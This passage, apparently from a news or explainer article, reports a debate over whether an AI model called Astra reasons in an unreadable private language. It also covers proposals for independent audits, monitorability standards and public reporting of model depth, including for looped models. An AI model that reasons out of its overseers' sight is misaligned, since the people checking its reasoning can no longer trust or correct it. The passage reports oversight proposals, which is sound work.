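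Several people on both sides of the dispute over whether Astra reasons in an unreadable private language want audits or standards. Dean Ball, who thinks it does not, compared the dispute to arguing about a company's finances on social media instead of having its accounts audited. He wants legislation that lets independent experts examine design decisions and report to the public. Pachocki supports mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors could enforce. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help write an industry standard for monitorability with precise technical specifications.

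Sheffield and colleagues propose that developers routinely report the depth of their models. A company that wants to keep its design secret could report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way. Pachocki's statement gives such a multiple, but the model he chose for comparison isn't public.

Readers still couldn't tell from a single multiple whether the model has a loop. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that the greatest depth a company uses in practice matters most, but that it would also be useful to know the greatest depth at which the model could readily run and still perform well. For a model with a fixed stack of separate layers, the two numbers should usually be close. For one trained to work with any number of passes, the second could be many times the first, and critics could use it to see how far the company could increase the depth without training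 a new model.
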